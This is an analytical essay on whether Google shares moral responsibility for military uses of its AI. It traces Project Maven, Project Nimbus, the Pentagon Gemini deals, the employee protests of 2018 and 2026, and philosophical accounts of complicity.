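# Is Google complicit in what its military customers do with its AI?

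## What has Google supplied to armed forces since 2017?

Google sells cloud computing and artificial intelligence to governments, and armed forces are among the users. Its first widely known military work was on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects and possible targets in surveillance data. Google left the programme after a staff revolt in 2018, then gradually returned to military work. It sold cloud services to Israel and the Pentagon, and later put its Gemini models, the AI behind its chatbot, on the Pentagon's unclassified systems and, in 2026, on its classified networks.

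Critics inside and outside Google hold that these sales make it complicit in harm that its customers do. Complicity here means responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. A government or its forces would be the principal wrongdoer, and Google would be a contributor. Much then depends on what Google sold, since few people would judge selling an army a payroll program the same way as selling it a bomb sight. Contract papers, press releases and leaked emails document the older deals fairly well, but much of what the public knows about the classified deal comes from anonymous sources.

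### Project Maven and the kill chain

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Maven in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of Maxar's imagery.

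Maven used computer vision. People first labelled the cars, buildings and people in still images by hand, finishing about 150,000 images by December 2017. A neural network was trained on these examples until it could recognise the same kinds of object in new pictures. It then ran over new drone footage and flagged anything that resembled one of those objects, and a human analyst decided what each flagged image showed.

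Google worked on the recognition software. EM360Tech reported that the contract let Maven use systems built on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning toolkit. Google confirmed its part to Vanian in March 2018, in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (2018). An internal work timeline quoted in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes the core of the job as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects". Google's engineers visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the software. They kept adjusting it with the military, including its user interface, and were considering "more challenging use-cases".

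A Google spokesperson said at the time that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". But The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that its purpose was to help analysts interpret footage so that the military could better target strikes against the Islamic State. The Pentagon had already announced in 2017 that intelligence analysts had used Maven for drone strikes in the Middle East. It is doubtful that Google's code had any part in those strikes, because Google's own timeline had the Beale analysts, the main testers, starting only in June 2018.

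Whether spotting a truck counts as an offensive use depends on how one regards the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from identifying a target to firing on it. American doctrine has six steps, and O'Reilly's *The Cyber Kill Chain®* defines the first five. "Find" means identifying a target and gathering intelligence about it. "Fix" means using sensors to establish where it is and when, and "track" means continuing to follow it. "Target" means choosing a weapon, weighing the risks and settling the plan of attack, and "engage" means ordering the strike and carrying it out. The Mitchell Institute's *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* (2023) lists "assess" as the sixth step, which means examining what the strike did. As the internal timeline describes it, Google's software was used for the first step and, to some extent, the third.

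Later versions of Maven assist at all six steps. The military now uses Maven's data and targeting functions through the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir. CSIS has pieced together how it works from public demonstrations and company documents. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target in live satellite or drone video. The system merges its feeds on one map, so that a user can locate the object and follow it. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Once the user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks nearby weapons, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch its effects through the sensors. Analysts remain responsible for checking the AI's labels.

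The system's main benefit is speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of live exercises that began in 2020, after Google had left. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. General John Cogbill of the corps said in a speech that the AI identifies potential targets and the system passes them digitally to a shooter, "thereby shortening a kill chain" (MeriTalk, 2024).

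### What Maven was worth to Google

Google worked on Maven through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in northern Virginia that held the contract. The terms barred press releases without mutual consent, and Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team wrote to colleagues that the Defense Department "will not say anything about Google without our approval". The press found out about Google's role in March 2018.

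The usual figure for the contract, about $9 million, comes from Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, who told a staff meeting that it was "only" that much. But in the leaked emails, written in September 2017 just after the deal, Black put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She added that, as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year".

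The Intercept took this last number for the revenue Google expected. Black may instead have meant the Pentagon's total planned spending on Maven. Later budgets fit that reading rather well, since the programme received $221 million for fiscal 2020 and the Pentagon asked for $250 million for the year after. Nobody has publicly reconciled the $9 million with the $15 million, and Google declined to comment on the emails. The contract itself seems to have been small, and Google's sales staff seem to have cared more about the business it could lead to. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud, for which the Pentagon was then offering a contract worth $10 billion over ten years, and described the fast-tracking of Google's security certification as "priceless".

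In June 2018, after thousands of employees had signed a petition against the work, Google announced that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, as The Intercept (2018) reported. The contract ran out in 2019, and Palantir became the programme's main industry partner.

### The contracts after Maven

| Date | Customer | What Google supplied | Known value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Pentagon, through ECS Federal | Object detection for drone video (Project Maven) | $9 million or $15 million | Executive's remark to staff; leaked emails |
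| April 2021 | Israeli government | Cloud and AI services (Project Nimbus) | About $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Official announcement |
| December 2022 | Pentagon | Cloud computing | Share of $9 billion | Press reports of the award |
| July 2025 | Pentagon's AI office | AI prototypes, advice and training | Up to $200 million | Official release; contract papers |
| December 2025 | Pentagon | Gemini on GenAI.mil, for unclassified work | Not published | Official releases |
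| February 2026 | Pentagon | Nothing: Google left the drone-swarm contest | $100 million contest | Anonymous sources; records seen by Bloomberg |
| April 2026 | Pentagon | Gemini on classified networks | Not published | Google's confirmation; official release; anonymous sources for the terms |

Project Nimbus is the only large sale on the list to a government other than that of the United States. In April 2021 Israel's finance ministry announced that Google and Amazon would provide "the government, the defense establishment, and others" with cloud services from data centres inside the country. Google has put the term at seven years, with possible extensions for up to 23. The customer rents storage and computing power and can use Google's AI tools, which include face detection, automatic sorting of images, object tracking and sentiment analysis (software that estimates mood or opinion). A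 Google spokesperson has described the work as concerning finance, health care, transport and education, and not highly sensitive or classified material, but the ministry's announcement plainly covered defence users as well. This does not establish that the Israeli army has used any particular tool, and the contract's value does not indicate how much of the work is military.

In December 2022 Google won a share of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's main contract for commercial cloud computing. This contract succeeded the one that had interested Google's sales team in 2017. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* puts the value of the whole contract, not just Google's share, at $9 billion.

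On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced generative AI awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend on each award, and it may have paid less. The office said the awards were for "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, in warfighting and intelligence as well as office work.

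The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of contracts, many passages blacked out, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to regularly exchange knowledge with the military, which goes well beyond a software licence. Google was to help inform the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", lead seminars on responsible use and take part in tabletop exercises. The military could share operational threats and plans with the companies to guide development. Later amendments added items to the Pentagon's purchase, but the government redacted their descriptions.

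On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to chatbots. Gemini was the first model on the site and, for some months, the only one. The site is for unclassified work and is rated impact level 5, the Pentagon's highest cloud security level for sensitive unclassified data.

Google and the War Department described the product differently. Google Cloud (2025) wrote of summarising policy handbooks, drawing up compliance checklists and speeding up contracting, though its examples also included risk assessments "for operational planning". The War Department (2025) promised a "battle-ready enterprise", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the software would help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). A general-purpose chatbot could fit both descriptions,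 but neither is evidence of how people have used it.

Use of the platform grew quickly. The Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million people who had used it in its first five months. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users by mid-June. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's figure from six weeks earlier, which counted everyone who had ever logged on, so the 1.5 million may well be a running total too. Google was the sole supplier until 31 August 2026, when ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

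### The drone swarm and the classified networks

Google has also turned down military work since Maven. It entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let a commander steer a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's entry was among the successful ones, but that the company told the government on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, that it was leaving. The date comes from an anonymous source. The evidence that Google left over ethical concerns is stronger, because Bloomberg's reporters saw records that mention an internal ethics review before the decision.

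Google officially told the Pentagon that it had left the drone swarm contest for lack of "resourcing". It said publicly that it wanted to concentrate on projects "where our models are most effective", according to the longer text of the story in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. The spokesperson did not answer questions about the ethics review. Later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", so the entrants could expect the work to move towards weapons. OpenAI, Palantir and xAI were among the companies chosen to compete.

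Two and a half months later, on 28 April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported the sale that matters most for the present dispute. Citing one unnamed person, it said Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work and for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) repeated the claim and quoted a Google statement defending access to its commercial models as "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The Pentagon declined to comment to Reuters.

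Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) gives stronger evidence for the central fact. A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement, and a Google spokesperson said the company had amended its existing contract and was providing access through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Google stressed that this did not include developing custom models for the Pentagon. In that respect the deal differs from Maven, where Google's engineers shaped the product around the analysts' work.

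Reports differ on when Google signed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, while The Next Web gives Tuesday 28 April. Bloomberg's date is more likely, since its source gave an hour and The Next Web may have used the day the news came out. Either way, Google signed within about a day of a letter in which hundreds of its employees asked it to refuse.

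On 1 May the Pentagon announced, in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy AI on its classified networks, at impact levels 6 and 7, for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after publishing the first version (Breaking Defense, 2026). For Google, the announcement looks like official notice of the April agreement, not a further sale. The Pentagon published no prices or contract text. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had withheld the substance of the contracts despite requests from Congress, and she asked for the full language of all eight (Warren, 2026). In September The Intercept was still waiting to get Google's classified-network papers through its lawsuit.

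The military uses classified networks for many purposes, including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters. The Maven Smart System runs on such networks and already includes language models, which let analysts question the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic supplied those models until 2026, when the government ordered the company's removal because of its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use. Palantir's chief executive has said that the system will probably add other companies' models. CSIS could not establish whether Gemini will be one of them.

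## What did employees object to in 2018 and 2026, and what did Google answer?

Google's staff were among the first to argue that its military work made it responsible for violence that others carry out. In 2018 thousands of them objected to Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse and published limits on what it would build. In 2026 hundreds objected to putting Gemini on classified networks, but Google, which had by then withdrawn those limits, signed the deal anyway.

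### The letter of April 2018

The first protest began with an internal blog post by the engineer Liz Fong-Jones, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to pick out people to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who then led Google's Open Research Group, said that if the company could do this work without any internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line".

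The protesters then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* (2018) printed their letter in full. They argued that "Google should not be in the business of war" and demanded that the company cancel Maven immediately and "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

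The case for these demands starts with what Google was making, which the signatories called a "customized AI surveillance engine" for detecting and tracking vehicles and other objects in drone imagery. A company that customizes a product for an army can hardly say that it merely failed to stop the army from buying it.

Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had already tried to reassure staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". The signatories replied that this excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that the military could easily use the software to help with those same tasks once Google had delivered it. They were right about where the programme was heading, though the software that now lets users order strikes is Palantir's, built after Google had left.

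The sentence that bears most directly on complicity is "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." Read strictly, it would make the maker of a tool answerable for everything anyone does with it, so Google would be as responsible for a strike as the officer who ordered it. The signatories needed only the weaker claim that the maker keeps some responsibility when someone else chooses the use, because then Google could not treat the Pentagon's decisions as none of its business. They did not argue for either version, but appealed to Google's stated values and its users' trust.

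Much of the rest concerns Google's own interests. They wrote that Maven would "irreparably damage" the brand, make it harder to hire, and put Google in the company of Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics. They also anticipated the reply that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, and argued that this did not make Maven "any less risky for Google", given its motto "don't be evil" and its reach into billions of lives. This answer concerns reputation and leaves open whether a wrong is less serious if a competitor is ready to commit it.

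The signatories also did not explain which killings would be wrong. They called it unacceptable to assist "military surveillance – and potentially lethal outcomes". The Software Ethics Casebook, a teaching resource, describes the letter's stance as clearly pacifist. A pacifist could accept the objection without that explanation, but a reader who thinks some wars are just would need it.

*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the petition by 4 April 2018. The Casebook puts the April total at nearly 4,000, and The Week's *Project Maven* later put it at more than 4,000. The counts may differ because employees kept signing.

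About a dozen employees resigned, Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, citing the technology site Gizmodo. Some left for ethical reasons and others over a lack of transparency. One said they had grown "less and less impressed" over a couple of months with how the company was treating people's concerns.

### The academics and targeted killing

In mid-May more than 90 academics in AI, ethics and computer science published their own letter. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* names Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani among the letter's authors. Asaro and Suchman had both testified to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, and Irani was a former Google employee. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) published the letter and a list of signatories as *Researchers in Support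 of Google Employees*. By 25 June the list had 1,179 signatories, including one who gave his position as senior intelligence analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The academics supplied the premise that the employees had left out. They wrote that through Maven, Google "becomes implicated in the questionable practice of targeted killings". They meant in particular signature strikes, in which the military attacks people because their behaviour, seen from the air, fits a pattern, without knowing what they have done. They noted that UN human rights rapporteurs and legal scholars had questioned whether such strikes were lawful, and that analysts had counted all adult men as militants. The academics thought more accurate image recognition would not help, because the fault lay in the rule for deciding whom to kill.

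This makes the charge much more specific and open to dispute on the facts. The academics did not document a signature strike that relied on Maven, let alone on Google's part of it. They inferred the connection from the kind of footage the software processed and the drones the Pentagon planned to use it with. Their fear that commanders would come to trust the software and be tempted to cut back human review was reasonable, but it was a prediction.

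They demanded that Google end the contract and promise not to develop military technology or let armed forces use the personal data it holds. They also wanted it to pledge to take no part in autonomous weapons, including building them, selling them or supporting their use, and to support efforts to ban them. Asaro also asked whether a global company with users around the world should use its technology "to bolster one country's military dominance."

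### What Google conceded in 2018

Google first defended the project in a statement, saying it was for "non-offensive purposes" and was meant "to save lives and save people from having to do highly tedious work" (quoted in Greig, 2018, *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department*). Google also told reporters that the contract was only a test and covered unclassified images.

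These replies barely address the employees' argument, which was that Google's software would help people who fire weapons, not that it would fire them itself. The assurance that a human reviews each flagged image doesn't cover what that person does next. The claim about saving lives is stronger, because an analyst who identifies vehicles correctly may spare bystanders. But Google offered no evidence for it, and would have had little to offer, since the software was still in development.

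By 13 April Google was preparing a set of ethical principles, as Fortune (2018) reported. In early June it told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract, and on 7 June Pichai published the AI Principles. A section headed "Applications we will not pursue" excluded weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help injure them. It also excluded surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

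The employees had asked for much more, a promise never to build warfare technology, but Google said it would go on working with the military, as the sociologist Antonio Casilli, an academic signatory, pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google* (2018). The words "principal purpose" also left room for argument. Google could have maintained that Maven's principal purpose was to sort video, and it could say the same, more convincingly, of a chatbot that drafts memos and also analyses targets. The 2018 wording, had it survived, therefore probably would not have clearly forbidden the classified Gemini deal, though a ban on warfare technology might have.

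Google dropped its bid for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract in 2018 because of its AI principles, according to Alex Turner, a former research scientist at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Also in 2018, DeepMind and several of its leaders signed a separate pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, worded almost exactly like the academics' third demand. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist.

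### How Google withdrew the pledges

Google became less tolerant of protest before it changed its policy. In April 2024 employees protested over Project Nimbus, and the company fired 50 people, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Pichai then wrote to all staff, "This is a business", and said it was not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The same year DeepMind employees asked management to review military customers' use of their technology and to set up a new body to govern it, citing reports that Israel was using AI for surveillance and targeting. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

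On 4 February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post announcing the new version and gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason (quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*, 2026). He has also argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

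The current principles refer to human oversight and conformity with international law and human rights. Google now appears to ask whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, instead of listing excluded uses. Hassabis told staff that the principles "haven't changed". Turner replied that a principle is something you commit to in advance so that you aren't talked out of it later, and that nobody can break a rule that amounts to deciding each case as it comes up.

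Turner is a party to the dispute, but on this point the texts support him. Google had listed things it would not do, and it later deleted the list. A company may reasonably prefer case-by-case judgement, since a fixed list can exclude harmless work and miss harmful work. But such judgement requires estimating the harms, which is harder when the customer may use the product for any lawful purpose on a network the supplier cannot see.

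DeepMind's leaders have still expressed confidence in the new approach. According to Telecom Live's *Google sent 'clear message' to employees worried about Pentagon deals*, DeepMind vice president Tom Lue told a staff meeting that Google had a "robust process" for reviewing uses, and the company told employees it was "leaning more" into national security work.

### The letter of April 2026

The second protest began about two months before the letter that made it public. In late February the Pentagon was threatening to blacklist Anthropic, a rival AI company, unless it dropped its contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner gathered about 250 signatures in DeepMind and Google's research division for a petition urging Jeff Dean to oppose a similar deal at Google. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight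 rules. An internal review body would advise on contracts, and a yearly report would tell all AI staff about any cases where management had overridden it. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai an open letter, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). A week later the number of signatories was around a thousand, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

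These signatories based their objection on what they knew from building the systems. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their statement that AI can "centralize power" and does make mistakes. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) quotes their view that "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses. They did not say that all military work was wrong. The harms that concerned them included the profiling of individuals and the targeting of innocent civilians.

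The signatories argued that Google could neither monitor nor limit how the Pentagon used Gemini on classified networks, because those networks are cut off from the public internet. Harmful uses might therefore occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). They concluded that Google could guarantee it would not become associated with such harms only by refusing all classified work. They also asked the company to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and to create a standing ethics board that included employees.

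The organisers said Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. They considered such language unenforceable because Pentagon policy does not let outside suppliers impose controls on its AI systems. One organiser told AFP that Google must refuse classified workloads "entirely for now", which suggests that better safeguards could have changed the demand.

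The weak point in the signatories' argument is the word "guarantee". Hardly any sale to a government comes with a guarantee against association with harm, and Google's unclassified contracts do not either. If a guarantee were the test, Google would have to stop much of its ordinary business. The signatories could have made the better argument that a supplier should keep enough knowledge and control to notice and respond to serious wrongdoing. By that standard, Turner's draft was an alternative to refusal, at least on paper. But he expected that the Pentagon "wouldn't want terms at all", and the organisers may have been right that refusal was the only option left in practice.

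### Google's defence of the classified deal

Google signed the deal the same day, according to Bloomberg. Turner, who learned of it from a group chat shortly before midnight, said Google never announced it to its staff. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied to the critics in a memo on Tuesday 28 April. He wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments and would continue to. He argued that staying engaged with governments on national security would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies, according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Walker's memo did not confirm the contract he was defending, and the researcher who spoke to Nolan said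 many colleagues still did not know about it.

Google spokesperson Jenn Crider said publicly that the company was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supplying AI for national security. She added that Google remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports her statement and also quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Gemini was saving thousands of working hours a week.

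Walker's argument is the most serious of these. If democracies will use AI in defence anyway, they may use it more responsibly with good suppliers than with bad ones, and a citizen who accepts that the country needs an army can reasonably want it to have good tools. But this supports working with the military in general, while the employees objected to the terms. Turner writes that even if one grants that the United States must not fall behind its rivals, Google could have supplied AI for the defensible uses and withheld it from the others.

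Crider's commitment is also weaker than it sounds, because the contract says only that the system "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" those purposes. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, added that Google must adjust its own safety settings if they prevent something lawful that the government wants to do. Google therefore believes in the consensus Crider mentioned but did not secure it in the contract.

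### The people who left

Several employees resigned over the April deal and said so publicly, as Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted in August. They included Turner and René Mayrhofer, the director for Android platform security. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass': Google director jumps ship* (Collins, 2026) reported Mayrhofer's departure on 12 June. He told colleagues in a farewell note that the classified deal had made his leaving "unavoidable". In the passages Business Today (2026) quoted, he also accused management of quietly dropping its carbon neutrality goal because of AI's energy use.

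Turner had centred his campaign on Jeff Dean, reasoning that Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not him. Dean left in August to found a startup with three senior colleagues, according to Axios. Turner welcomed his departure as honouring the 2018 weapons pledge, but acknowledges that no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal.

Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google "seems to have no right to control or veto" the Pentagon's use of its AI and seems to have little visibility into it, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

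Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route power through the electricity grid more efficiently. After learning about Project Nimbus, she began to question her own part in the company (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she came to call her project "building the nice face of the devil". When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She said that those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language".

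She stopped work the day after the classified deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. Her case extends the charge of complicity from companies to individuals. Nothing indicates that her software had any military use, but she thought that beneficial projects like hers made the company look respectable, and that staying would make her part of what it did for the American and Israeli militaries. Her connection to military work was much looser than that of the Maven engineers, and many people would think it too loose to make her blameworthy, though it still gave her a reason to leave.

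Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, has channels for employees to raise concerns, and forbids retaliation. But Liguori's contract banned her from criticising the company for the rest of her life, and staff told the BBC that such clauses frightened them into silence. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported on 5 November that other British researchers had checked their contracts after the resignations and found the same clause. That week a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Google has dropped the clause for new hires. The researchers also want existing contracts rewritten, which Google has not done, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Deleting the clause would protect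 staff better than a promise not to enforce it, because management could go back on the promise.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 and held firm in 2026

In 2018, employees knew what product Google was building and objected that no company like theirs should build it. In 2026, the signatories objected to losing knowledge and control of how Google's AI was used. Gemini already existed for other purposes, and nobody could tell them what the Pentagon would do with it. Their demand was narrower than the one in 2018, and fewer people signed it, though those who did were quite senior. One might have expected Google to accept it more readily.

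Competition alone does not explain the difference. Nolan suggests that in 2026, unlike in 2018, Google could point to other suppliers with similar terms, including OpenAI and xAI. But the 2018 signatories were already rebutting that argument when they wrote about Microsoft and Amazon.

Refusing the Pentagon had become riskier for Google by 2026. Maven was a small contract, and Google could end its part by letting it expire. In 2026 the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing its terms, and had ordered defence contractors to stop using the company's products. Google could reason that it would be treated the same way if it refused. Turner warned Google's lawyers of this risk in March, when he urged them to back Anthropic in court. Microsoft filed a brief in that case, but Google did not.

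Employees had also lost much of their power to organise. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers generally. She said Google had learned from 2018 and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees also had less time to act. In 2018, about three months passed between the first press reports and the company's decision, whereas in 2026 the open letter reached Pichai on the day Google signed.

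Management's own wishes probably mattered more than any of this. Google removed the weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, when it was already rebuilding its defence business. The ultimatum may explain why Google accepted such weak terms, but the company had already decided that it wanted the work. When employees protested in 2018, Google had no published policy on military AI and the question was still open, but by 2026 it had decided against them.

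Some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google in early 2026 because it had dropped Maven under pressure from staff in 2018, according to a March New York Times article that Turner quotes. A former official said that when Dean and other Google researchers signed the brief for Anthropic, they added to the worry that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

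## What makes a supplier complicit in someone else's wrong?

The employees who wrote in 2018 that Google could not outsource moral responsibility did not explain how a toolmaker comes to share responsibility for an act that someone else chooses. Legal and moral philosophers have long studied that question, mostly through cases of burglars, lookouts and hired killers. They broadly agree that an accomplice, the usual legal word for a contributor, is responsible for their own conduct, while someone else commits the wrong itself. They disagree about whether the accomplice's help must have any effect and what the accomplice must know or want. Those disagreements matter for a company that sells software to an army and never sees what the army does with it.

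### Contributing, joining in and standing close by

The most detailed treatment of the subject is *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, an Italian doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. The book distinguishes complicity from several relations that people often confuse with it.

People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, because what each of them does is part of the wrong. Joseph Reagle, a scholar of digital culture, explains in his book summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* that the lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery are co-principals along with the people holding the guns. A contributor helps the people who carry out the wrong but isn't one of them. Reagle counts a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm as a contributor to the harm that others later do with it. But he counts consultants as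 co-principals if they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people.

A technology company that adapts its product for one customer is therefore fairly close to the line. Reagle's consultants cross it because they work towards the wrongful aim. Google's Maven engineers shared a plan with the military to find vehicles and people in drone video, but that plan isn't wrongful in itself, and customising the software would not make them joint perpetrators of an unlawful strike.

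Mere association with wrongdoing is not complicity. Lepora and Goodin's examples are connivance (tacit assent), condoning, consorting with wrongdoers and being near them. Each becomes complicity only when it helps or encourages the wrong, as when criminals commit another crime because they know a witness will keep quiet. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, thought her electricity project made Google look respectable. That would amount to complicity only if the good reputation had made the military work easier to sell or continue, and nobody has shown that it did.

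The law sometimes holds people liable for what others do, even when they are not at fault themselves. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, calls this vicarious liability and gives the examples of a parent answering for a child and a commanding officer answering for subordinates. Complicity, however, requires a culpable act by the accomplice, so showing that a customer did something terrible is not enough to show that Google is complicit.

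### Must the help make a difference?

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, developed his account of complicity for cases in which no single person's act seems to matter. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, which Levine retells in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. About 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 airmen took part, and just as many people would have died if one plane had stayed home. Each airman could truthfully say he made no difference. Kutz thinks each airman is still accountable for the firestorm because he intentionally took part in the raid.

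Kutz's Complicity Principle, which Collins and de Haan (2021) quote and criticise in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, is that I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". I participate when I do my part in what I see as a common project, so long as the others understand the project in much the same way. In *Problematic Accountability*, a chapter of his book on complicity, Kutz extends this from conspiracies to contracts and employment.

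Under this principle, a supplier's complicity depends on how it understood its own work. A company whose engineers visit military analysts and rebuild the software around their work plausibly takes part in the army's project, while a shop that sells the army a laptop does not. Kutz holds that participants do not answer for acts outside any plausible version of the shared goal. A supplier that joined an effort to find militants would therefore not answer for an operator who used the software to stalk a former girlfriend.

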